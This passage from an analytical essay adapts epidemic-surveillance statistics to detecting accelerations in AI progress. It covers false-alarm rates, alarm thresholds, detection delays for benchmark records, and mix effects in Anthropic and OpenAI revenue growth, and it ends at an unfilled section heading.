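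Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12) and 45% over five years. Successive checks on an AI trend share most of their data, so the real figures would be lower, but still well above 1%. Foox and colleagues give the standard version of this calculation for an alarm that sounds when a figure is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. On independent, normally distributed data, such an alarm sounds falsely about once in 370 checks, which is about once a year for daily checks and once in 31 years for monthly ones.

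Monitoring several series also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent benchmarks and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is almost 10%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of series, so each benchmark would get 0.1%. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* notes that such corrections can be extremely conservative. They would be extremely conservative for AI, because a new model tends to raise many benchmarks at once, so ten benchmarks give far fewer than ten independent chances of a false alarm.

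### What an alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common real accelerations are, as well as on the false-alarm rate of 38%. For illustration, we can assume that the alarm detects 90% of accelerations and that any monitored period has a 10% chance of containing one. Neither figure comes from Ho and colleagues. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 would contain an acceleration, and the alarm would sound in 90 of those. It would also sound in 38% of the other 900, which is 342. Only 90 of the 432 alarms would be right, which is 21% rather than the 62% that the false-alarm rate might suggest.

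In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the chance of an acceleration before looking at the data,

chance that an alarm is right = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

An alarm would be right 42% of the time at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, 14%, and 16% of the time at the highest, 54%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and detection stayed at 90%, an alarm would be right 91% of the time. The prior chance of an acceleration matters just as much. Someone who already put that chance at 30% should raise it to 50% after an alarm with a 38% false-alarm rate.

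With these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. No alarm sounds in 568 of the 1,000 periods, and only 10 of those contain an acceleration. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10% to 1.8%, whereas an alarm only doubles the original 10%.

Adding a second alarm on a different measure would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 21% to 38% if the two alarms' errors were independent. The increase would be much smaller if both measures relied on the same models and similar tests.

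### Looking for a rise in the acceleration

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes an alarm for increases in the acceleration of capability. Orban calls such an increase a "jolt" and suggests that AI may be in a period of sustained jolts. If C is capability, a jolt occurs when the third derivative, C‴, is positive, and its size is C‴ ÷ C.

But ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition. If C = exp(kt), the third derivative is k³exp(kt), so the jolt is k³, which is always positive. Even C = t³ has a positive third derivative, although its doubling time gets longer. A time horizon in hours that doubled every seven months would always count as jolting. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is not enough to make doubling times shrink, but still uses it as the test.

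The paper also defines a version without units, C‴C ÷ (C′C″), which equals 1 for any steady exponential and 3 for a curve such as 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at time T. Values above 1 would therefore be a better sign of faster-than-exponential growth than a positive jolt. An easier test is to check whether the slope of log C rises, which requires only two derivatives.

Each extra derivative amplifies measurement noise. Suppose the logarithm of a time horizon rises by exactly 1 each quarter, but one measurement is 0.2 too high. Subtracting each value from the next gives the quarterly gains, which have errors of 0.2 and −0.2. Taking differences again gives errors of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2, and a third round gives 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. If every measurement has an independent error, the standard deviation of the errors is 1.4 times the original after one round, 2.4 times after two and 4.5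 times after three.

Each further round of differencing increases the noise more than the signal of a real acceleration. If the gain rises from 1 to 1.5 a quarter and stays there, the first differences are 0.5 higher from then on. The second differences show a single spike of 0.5, and the third show 0.5 followed by −0.5, so a lasting change now looks like a brief one. Without smoothing, more frequent data makes the errors larger, because a third derivative requires dividing by the cube of the time between measurements. Going from quarterly to monthly data makes them 27 times larger.

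Orban smooths the data by fitting short polynomial curves to a moving window. The detector then uses the height, shape and duration of peaks in the third derivative to identify jolts. On simulated series, it detected 95% of jolts with a 5% false-alarm rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% rate when noise was high. If the prior chance of a jolt were 10%, 68% of alarms would be correct at low noise and 39% at high noise. These results are not comparable with the apparently worse ones from Ho and colleagues, because the two simulations have different noise and different definitions of success. Orban has not tested the detector on real data, and says that suitable long series don't yet exist.

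### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds. Let F be the cost of responding when there is no acceleration, and M the extra harm from failing to respond to a real one. If the chance of a real acceleration is p, responding is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F ÷ (F + M)

An alarm that is right 21% of the time is worth acting on if a miss does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true if the response to an alarm is a few days of extra testing, but it is less likely if the response is to stop training new models.

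The next table uses the same costs to compare three invented threshold settings for one alarm, again with a 10% chance of acceleration. The average cost per period is 0.1 × (share missed) × M + 0.9 × (false-alarm rate) × F, and the last three columns give it in units of F.

| Threshold | Detected | False-alarm rate | Cost if M = 2F | Cost if M = 5F | Cost if M = 20F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
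| Medium | 70% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| High | 40% | 1% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1.21 |

The high threshold is best if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the medium one if it is five times as bad, and the low one if it is twenty times as bad. The best threshold therefore can't be calculated from the data alone. In *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak surveillance systems*, Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026) likewise say that each country has to decide how many false measles alerts it will accept for a faster response.

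Existing outbreak alarms reflect choices that may not suit AI. Enki and colleagues scored their algorithms with a rule that favors sounding the alarm only when the probability of an outbreak is above 98.5%. By the formula above, this threshold is right if a false alarm is about 66 times as bad as a miss. That ratio is reasonable for staff who monitor thousands of diseases, most of whose outbreaks are small. A missed acceleration in AI could be much more serious, and there are only a few series to check.

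But giving too much weight to misses makes the alarm useless. Foox and colleagues compared their methods using a score that can favour either catching outbreaks or avoiding false alarms. When they put the most weight on catching outbreaks, a simple rule based on percentage changes scored best. It caught 89% of outbreaks but also sounded on 74.5% of the days without one.

Methods that detect outbreaks earlier can also give more false alarms. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, compared a daily version of the improved Farrington algorithm with RAMMIE, another method used in England. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. But it gave a false alarm on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, or about 17 days a year for each series, while the Farrington algorithm did so on 1.9%,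 or about 7 days a year. The ranking of the methods hardly changed between types of data, so Noufaily and colleagues advise users to choose by their own priorities.

A threshold also has to be reset when the noise changes. In the measles simulations, the noise came from other illnesses that cause a rash. Arnold and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the share of outbreaks detected and the share of alerts that are right. When the level of other illnesses was steady, accuracy could reach about 90% even with inaccurate tests. When those illnesses came in waves and were much more common than measles, accuracy with the same tests was 80% or less, and at the highest levels the system was permanently on alert. New AI benchmarks and clusters of model releases could cause similar waves. After a change like METR's switch to new tasks in November 2026, the analyst should rerun the simulations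 before using the old threshold.

A practical compromise is to use two thresholds with different responses. After a crossing of the lower threshold, analysts could rerun the tests, check for changes in the benchmarks and ask developers for internal data. Expensive measures such as delaying a release would require either a crossing of the higher threshold or confirmation from those checks. The lower alarm could then be wrong four times out of five without doing much harm, if the people who receive it know that rate.

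## How soon an acceleration can be detected

Raising an alarm earlier without causing more false alarms requires more information, and information arrives at a limited rate. Epidemiologists have estimated how long they must therefore wait to detect a new wave, and a similar calculation is possible for AI.

### Why a new wave is hard to see

Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, studied how quickly a change in R could be detected if every case were reported immediately. They used the renewal equation to simulate 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with R rising above 1 or falling below it at various speeds. For each day, they made two estimates of the probability that R was above 1: a real-time estimate from the cases up to that day, and a hindsight estimate from the whole epidemic. They defined the delay as how much later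 the real-time estimate reached a given level of confidence than the hindsight estimate did.

Detecting a rise took at least 5 to 10 times longer than detecting a fall, and about as long as the disease's average generation interval. These are best-case figures, because the simulations had no missing or late reports and the estimates assumed the correct generation interval.

The difference arises because a new wave starts when there are few infections, whereas governments usually impose controls when there are many. Suppose an agency counts 30 new cases in a period when it would expect 25 if R were 1. With a flat prior, which treats all values of R as equally likely beforehand, the chance that R is above 1 equals the chance that a Poisson count with a mean of 25 is 30 or less, which is about 86%. With 300 cases against an expected 250, the proportional rise is the same, but the chance that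 R is above 1 is about 99.9%.

Parag and Donnelly express this through the *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For R it is

Fisher information = λ ÷ R

where λ is the number of cases expected in the period if R were 1. The inverse, R/λ, is the smallest variance that an estimate of R can have when there is plenty of data, so the standard error is at least √(R/λ). If R is 1.2, that is 0.22 with 25 expected cases and 0.07 with 250. For an R of 1.2 to be two standard errors above 1, λ has to reach 120. An agency expecting 100 cases a day would get there in little more than a day, but one expecting 5 a day could need more than three weeks. R is also in the denominator, so a rise in R slightly reduces the information from the same number of expected cases.

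Imperfect reporting makes the difference worse. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, consider an alarm that sounds when reported cases reach a fixed number. If a share ρ of infections is reported after a delay τ, and infections grow at rate r, reported cases reach that number later than infections do by

ln(1/ρ) ÷ r + τ

If half of infections are reported and the delay equals one doubling time, the alarm is two doubling times late. When infections are falling, late reports make the count look too high while missing reports make it look too low, so the delay is subtracted instead of added, and with the same figures the two errors cancel out. In simulations of COVID-19, reporting problems delayed the best time to start a lockdown by two to four weeks, but the best time to end one by less than a week. Using the growth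 rate instead of R didn't help, because both lose the same share of their information.

### What carries over to AI

Upward changes are not always harder to detect. Parag and Donnelly point out that a rise in R can be detected without much delay if there are already many cases and the rise affects most of them. The ratio of 5 to 10 is therefore of little use for AI, where growth is already under way. A capability frontier also gains only a few data points a year, whether growth speeds up or slows down, so if records arrive at regular intervals, a slowdown is as hard to confirm as an acceleration of the same size. In AI as in epidemics, however, how soon a change can be detected depends on the number of informative events.

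For a capability trend, the equivalent of √(R/λ) is the standard error of a fitted slope:

standard error = s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the typical scatter of the scores around the line, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. The sum grows as more models are released and their dates span a longer time. For evenly spaced releases, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the monitoring time to the power of 1.5, so doubling the time cuts the error by almost two-thirds.

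Suppose record scores on the ECI scatter around the trend by 2 points and a new record arrives every month and a half. After three months there are three records, at 0, 0.125 and 0.25 years. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 0.031, so the standard error of the estimated growth rate is 2 ÷ √0.031, or about 11 points a year. The change to detect might be about 7 points a year, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

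| Months since the change | Records | Error of the new slope, in points a year | Chance of detection with 5% false alarms | Chance of detection with 38% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 15% | 62% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 40% | 86% |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 75% | 98% |
| 12 | 9 | 2 | 96% | over 99% |

With a strict threshold, the analyst would probably need about nine months to detect a near-doubling of the pace. This is optimistic, because the table is for an analyst who knows the old slope exactly, knows when the change happened, checks only once and has every score immediately. If the fifth record has no score yet at six months, the error is 7 instead of 5.

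The same proportional change is easier to detect when progress is already fast. If the frontier is rising by 14 points a year instead of 7, a doubling adds twice as many points. With the same noise, the chance of detecting it within six months is 87%.

### Checking the assumptions

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 1.7 months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a similar figure, a median of about seven weeks at the top. A month and a half is therefore slightly too short an estimate of the typical interval between records. The intervals also vary widely. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, during which a method based on records would have had no new data.

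The assumed scatter of 2 points reflects the uncertainty an analyst faces in real time, when the newest scores have not yet settled. Epoch AI fits all models together, so new results can change the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) on an earlier Epoch AI page and 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) by September 2026. The newest record-setter on the September list, Claude Fable 5, had a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. The 13 records lie only about 1.2 points from a straight line, but their scores had time to settle. With a scatter of 1.2 points, the chance of detection would reach 75% after six months instead of nine.

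Epoch AI's forecast provides another rough check. It extends the trend at 14 points a year, with a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, the new trend would have risen above the band in mid-November, about five months later. If the pace had increased only to 21 points a year, the new trend would still be 2.5 points below the top of the band on 1 January 2027.

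### Why simulated alarms were faster

In simulations, Ho and colleagues detected accelerations within two to three months, which is sooner than these figures imply. Most of the difference probably comes from their 38% false-alarm rate. In the table, accepting that rate raises the chance of detection after three months from 15% to 62%.

The paper's simulated data also had many more models close to the trend. The main example has 60 models a year, or 15 in three months. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the simulated scatter of 0.05 units is about 1.2 ECI points. Fifteen models that close to the trend would give a slope error of about 4 points a year instead of 11, although the rule relied mainly on the models that set records. Real developers also release many models, but most are well behind the frontier. The models released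 in July 2026 scored from 145 to 162.

Ho and colleagues' equation for the simulated capabilities also includes random error only before the acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the code also left out the error afterward, the slope after the acceleration was unrealistically easy to measure.

The slope formula does match one of the simulation results. It implies that the wait grows roughly as the noise to the power of two-thirds, so detection should take four times as long with eight times the noise. In the simulations, it took 4.1 times as long. But the formula also implies that larger accelerations can be detected much sooner, an effect that false alarms may have hidden in the simulations.

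### What would shorten the wait

The next table shows how long it would take to reduce the error to about 3 points a year, the level reached after nine months under the original assumptions.

| Change to the original assumptions | Months needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Half the scatter | 5.2 |
| Twice as many records, with independent errors | 7.5 |
| Three measures with independent errors | 5.8 |
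| Three measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 7.7 |

Reducing the noise helps most. Epoch AI says that benchmarks covering a wider range of difficulty make its scores more precise. Testing every new flagship model promptly on the same hard benchmarks would also make them more precise. But better tests can remove only measurement error, and some of the scatter is real because progress comes in jumps. The o1 model scored 6 points more than the record-setting model released three months earlier, while GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, scored only 0.3 points more than it. If half of the assumed variance were real, detecting an acceleration would still take about seven months even with perfect tests.

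An analyst could get more data points by including models just below the record, which can also help show when progress has stalled. As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's list had no new record since 9 June, and the best score was more than 2 points below the trend. A line fitted only to records does not reflect that gap. However, extra models help less if their errors are related. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day, and counting them as three independent data points would exaggerate the precision.

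Filling in values for the days between releases adds no information. With a year of daily values, a standard regression program would report a slope error of about 0.4 points a year instead of 2, even though the number of models would be the same. Epoch AI used daily series as one of its checks on the 2024 acceleration, but it tested their stability by removing whole blocks of neighbouring days, which avoids treating each day as independent. Testing unreleased models would add information. A developer that tested its best internal model every month would have 12 results a year, though successive versions of one model would share many strengths and weaknesses.

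Using several measures helps only to the extent that their errors differ. For example, a model that is unusually good at code for its release date could raise all three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three measures provide only as much information as one and a half independent ones. A measure of something else, such as how much useful work AI completes inside companies, could therefore add more than another coding benchmark, even if it were somewhat noisier.

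### Better data or better statistics

Parag and Donnelly conclude that better and more varied data would help early detection more than further improvements to the statistics. Their simulations used EpiFilter, a method that Parag (2021), in *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence*, designed to minimize the average squared error. Long delays remained even with this method, so they inferred that the delays must come from the data.

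The choice of method still matters. Parag's earlier paper shows that after a long enough run of days without cases, the Cori method's estimate of R returns to the prior. EpiFilter copes better with such periods because it doesn't discard everything outside a short window. The 2022 simulations also didn't include the additional data that Parag and Donnelly recommend, such as measurements of virus in wastewater. In the 2025 paper, Parag and colleagues say that researchers are still assessing how much wastewater and genetic data can improve early warnings. They expect the same difference between rises and falls to return if those data are also late and incomplete.

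The slope errors above were calculated by letting the new trend start at any height. If the analyst instead assumes that it starts exactly where the old one ended, as Ho and colleagues did by joining their two lines, the error after six months falls from 5 to 3 points a year. This shortens the wait to detect an acceleration in AI from nine months to about six, almost as large a reduction as adding two more independent measures would give.

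But the assumption that the lines join can be wrong. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a faster trend. Suppose a new kind of model raises every later score by 3 points but leaves the pace unchanged. After six months, the joined lines would show an acceleration of 8 points a year, more than the 7 the analyst was looking for. After twelve months, the false acceleration would shrink to about 4 points a year. Fitting the lines separately avoids this error, but a real acceleration then takes longer to detect.

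Parag and Donnelly's conclusion therefore holds for AI once the analyst has a sensible method. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that analysts check repeatedly as they arrive. This could control the false-alarm rate much better, but analysts still can't distinguish a jump from a faster trend with only three scores. They need more scores, or evidence from developers about what has changed.

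## Applying the methods to usage and revenue data

AI usage and revenue figures can come out far more often than record benchmark scores, which should make an acceleration quicker to detect. But most of these series don't count events the way case reports do. Also, the best-known sign of an acceleration in them, the jump in AI revenue in early 2026, comes partly from adding two companies' revenues together.

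### What the available series count

| Series | What it counts | Frequency and delay | What can change the figures later | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census survey | Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | Every two weeks, 18 days late | New wording of the question | The self-employed, households, other countries |
| Filed revenue | Sales in a quarter | Quarterly, about a month late | Restatements, which are rare | Private companies, free use |
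| Run rates | Recent sales scaled up to a year | Irregular | New definitions | Companies that announce nothing |
| User counts | People who were active, or who pay | Irregular | New definitions | Use inside other companies' products |
| Token volumes | Pieces of text that models read or write | Daily on some platforms | New ways of splitting up text | Traffic on other platforms |
| AI-written code | Code that carries an AI tool's label | Potentially daily | Late uploads and deletions | Private or unlabelled code |

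The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best official series for the United States. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau contacts 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Results for the period ending 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October. Because the delay is short and regular and the results arrive complete, they don't need nowcasting.

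Changes to the survey question cause more trouble. Until November 2025, the bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes took two years to rise from 3.7% to about 10%. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to 17% almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, which led businesses to include uses such as marketing and administration. An alarm run on the combined series would have signaled a large acceleration. The analyst should allow for a shift in level on the date the question changed and compare only the slopes before and after it.

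On 19 October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. It also gave new examples, such as customer-service agents and sales forecasting, which could remind more businesses of tools they already use.

Different surveys also give very different levels of adoption, so growth rates are comparable only within one survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which a yes-or-no question can't reveal.

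User counts have similar problems, and companies choose when to publish them. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), but a single figure isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

### Which series resemble case counts

Each case report records a new event with a date, so counts of case reports measure incidence. The Census survey measures something like prevalence, the share of people who have a disease at a given time. Monthly users and subscription revenue are also closer to prevalence than to incidence. Suppose a product has 10 million users, gains a million a month and loses none. Its user count rises 10% in the first month, but the number of new users stays the same each month. Putting the user count into the renewal equation would give an R above 1, although R for new users would be 1.

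AI-written code is the public data most similar to case reports. Some coding tools label each change they make with the tool's name. A change usually carries the date the programmer saved it, and it may appear in a public repository days or weeks later. An analyst who copied these repositories regularly could use the two dates to build a reporting triangle. But a tool that started adding its label by default would create a false surge, and the data would miss most commercial code, which is private.

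Token volumes are good for estimating growth because platforms count tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) as they process them. The public figures are incomplete, though. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, as evidence that Google is gaining market share, but OpenRouter can count only its own customers' requests.

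None of these public series supports an estimate of R, because none shows which users recruited which others.

Revenue has no reporting triangle either, because a quarter's total arrives all at once. Earlier estimates have to rely on run rates, which can be misleading. Forlini notes that a run rate may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

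Short periods exaggerate changes. A company that charges for usage would earn 11% more in March than in February just because March has three more days. Compounded over a year, that 11% looks like 3.4-fold growth. Changing how a figure is defined can distort it even more. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting. If so, the revision was large enough to cancel most of a quarter's growth.

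Run rates can still be useful. Anthropic announced one of $47 billion in May 2026, and Willison (2026) argued that the company was unlikely to have made it up, since lying to investors would be securities fraud. The later accounts support this, showing second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion annualized. But companies tend to announce run rates when they are raising money or have good news.

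### The revenue jump of early 2026

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd added up the revenue of the frontier AI companies except Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. The logarithmic growth rate rose from 1.16 to 1.55 to 2.08 a year, and the doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

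Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game, and a company that spends more on AI is probably getting something useful from it. But Todd also noticed that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue increased, the growth rate of the total rose towards Anthropic's.

This can happen even if neither company's growth rate changes. In the next table, the slower group starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the faster one grows 10-fold.

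| Year | Slower group | Faster group | Total | Growth of total | Faster group's share | Log-odds of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – | 10% | −2.20 |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold | 24% | −1.15 |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold | 48% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold | 72% | 0.95 |

The total's growth rate rises by a third between the first year and the third. Let s be the faster group's share, and let r₁ and r₂ be the growth rates of the slower and faster groups. The total's growth rate is the weighted average (1 − s)r₁ + s·r₂. As s rises, that average rises at a speed of

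s(1 − s)(r₂ − r₁)²

The effect is small when the faster group is tiny, peaks when the two groups are equal in size, and fades once the faster group dominates. With these numbers, the overall growth rate rises by 0.10 a year at the start and by 0.28 a year when the groups are equal. The overall rate cannot exceed the faster group's rate.

By the same arithmetic, the changing mix of companies accounts for only a little over a quarter of the rise in the growth rate that Todd reports between 2025 and early 2026. If OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's grew 10-fold, combined growth of 4.7-fold means that Anthropic's share rose from 18% to 39% during the year. If each company had kept growing at the same rate, their combined revenue would have grown at an annualised 5.5-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the remaining rise came from faster growth at Anthropic, which Todd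 reports was growing at an annualised 81-fold in that quarter, meaning that its revenue tripled in three months (3⁴ = 81).

An acceleration caused by a change in the mix matters to somebody planning data centres, who has to meet the total demand, but it is poor evidence that AI products have started to improve faster.

### Tracking the faster group's share

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a new variant spreads within a larger epidemic. They follow the variant's share, s, using the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). If both strains grow steadily, the ratio of their sizes grows exponentially, so

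log-odds at time t = log-odds at the start + (r₂ − r₁)t

The log-odds follow a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. In the table above, they rise by 1.05, or ln(10/3.5), every year, even while the total appears to accelerate.

The faster group's share gives a clear signal in six months, while total revenue gives almost none in a year. Over six months, the share rises from 10% to 16%, and its log-odds rise by 0.52. If every revenue figure has an independent error of about 5%, the error in that rise is about 0.10. The total's quarterly growth goes from 41% in the first quarter to 45% in the fourth, which is a change of 0.03 on a logarithmic scale, with an error of about 0.09.

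The analyst can also use the line to forecast. With a starting value of −2.20 and a slope of 1.05, the faster group should reach half the total after about 2.1 years. If the slope is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, it would take between 1.8 and 2.6 years.

Comparing two groups also cancels out errors common to both. March has more days than February for both groups, so the extra days don't change their ratio. But the slope rises whether the faster group speeds up or the slower one stalls, so it can't show which happened. An analyst also has to choose the groups in advance, because among fifty tiny products a few will triple by luck.

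### What happened to revenue next

Todd's main question was whether Anthropic would keep growing 10-fold a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's pace. The accounts for the next two quarters give a fairly clear answer. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Annualised growth of total | Anthropic's share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 3.8 | – | 27% | −1.0 |
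| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | about 6 | 4.2-fold | 44% | −0.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 8.4-fold | 63% | 0.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 4.8-fold | 63% | 0.5 |

Anthropic's numbers come from its stock-market filing, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. OpenAI's come from 金融界 and from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The $6 billion for OpenAI's first quarter is an estimate based on the $2 billion a month that the company reported in the spring, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. If OpenAI earned less than that in the first quarter, the total grew even faster in the second.

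By the third quarter, the total was growing at almost the same annualised rate as in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each grew by nearly half in those three months. This was a slowdown for Anthropic, which had grown 144% the quarter before, while OpenAI sped up from 3- to 4-fold a year to an annualised 5-fold.

The log-odds show that the changing mix was not the only cause of the acceleration. If both companies had grown at constant rates, the log-odds would have risen in a straight line. Instead they rose by 0.8 in half a year, rose by another 0.8 in a single quarter, and then stopped rising, so at least one company's growth rate must have changed.

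The two companies count revenue differently. According to 金融界, Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partners' sales. If this inflated Anthropic's revenue by 20% in every quarter, all the log-odds would be 0.18 too high, but their slope would be the same. A change in the proportion of sales made through partners would distort the slope.

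More recent figures point to a further slowdown. Forlini cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, which is about 2.3-fold growth when annualised. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, Anthropic's share will start rising again even though its revenue growth has slowed.

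Revenue therefore probably grew unusually fast for about half a year, mainly because of Anthropic, and then returned to roughly its earlier pace. The official figures came too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic first published its second-quarter revenue in late October, and about a week later an update showed that growth had already slowed. Run rates showed the surge in April and May, but not whether it would last.

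### When an average hides a fast-growing group

Adding groups together can also conceal an acceleration in a small group. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a mild example. Overall AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, although it was rising among firms with at least 20 employees. Most businesses are smaller than that, so they largely determine the average.

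In epidemiology, this error can make a growing outbreak look stable. In *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, Parag and Obolski (2023) show that a national R is an average of the local values, weighted by each area's active infections. Suppose one area has 90% of active infections and an R of 0.9, while another has 10% and an R of 1.5. The national R is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.96, which suggests that the epidemic is shrinking, even though cases in the second area are growing by half every generation.

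Parag and Obolski propose the *risk-averse reproduction number*, E, which weights each area by its R instead of its infections:

E = (sum of the squared local R values) ÷ (sum of the local R values)

In the example, E is (0.81 + 2.25) ÷ 2.4, or 1.28. These weights come from the statistics of experimental design and minimize the largest uncertainty among the local estimates. Growing areas usually have few cases and uncertain estimates, so they get more weight than in the ordinary average.

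Parag and Obolski compared the two measures on data from 20 cities during Israel's 2021 Delta wave. R was the slowest of their measures to signal the resurgence, and Delta already made up about 70% of cases by then. E had signaled it twelve days earlier by rising above 1. When they required 95% confidence, the lead shrank to two days. In New York, Illinois and New Zealand, E reached that level of confidence during the two weeks they examined, but R did not. E gave no advantage in the United Kingdom, where local epidemics rose and fell together. E was also slower to show that an epidemic was under control.

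Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) extend this to criticize the threshold itself in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*. An R of 1 can mean that every group is stable, or that decline in one group offsets growth in another. They found both cases in the Veneto region of Italy in 2020. Around 30 August and 15 September, R was about 1, but infections were growing in several provinces and E was above 1. Around 30 November, the provinces were stable, and R and E agreed.

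The highest R among the groups is an unreliable warning sign when data are noisy, because some group will nearly always have a high estimate by chance. In Veneto, the maximum signalled growth almost all the time. In theory it is still the correct test, since an epidemic can keep growing as long as any group has an R above 1. Parag and colleagues describe E as a compromise between the average and the maximum.

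E can also miss growth in a single group. Parag and colleagues show that an E of 1 means every group is stable if the simple average of the local R values is also 1. If that average is not 1, E can still be 1 when one group has an R of 1.2 and another has an R of 0.6. With five groups, E is about 1 when one has an R of 1.6 and the other four have an R of 0.5. Calculating E also requires data for each group, and Parag and colleagues acknowledge that some divisions, such as differences in immunity or behaviour, are hard to observe.

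The threshold of 1 is little use for AI revenue, but the weighting could help. An adaptation for illustration replaces R with annual growth factors. The two groups that grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold then have an E of (12.25 + 100) ÷ 13.5, or 8.3. E stays at 8.3 while both groups keep growing at those rates, so changes in their shares of revenue can't trigger an alarm. If the faster group sped up to 15-fold while it still had only 10% of revenue, E would jump to 12.8, while the total's growth would rise only from 4.2-fold to 4.7-fold.

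However, E depends on how the analyst divides up the market. Splitting the slower company into two products that both grow 3.5-fold would lower E from 8.3 to 7.3, even though the market itself hadn't changed. Tiny products, whose growth is the noisiest, would count as much as large ones with the same growth. E is safest to use on a short, fixed list of large companies or products, alongside the total and the individual growth rates.

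### Saturation, prices and automated use

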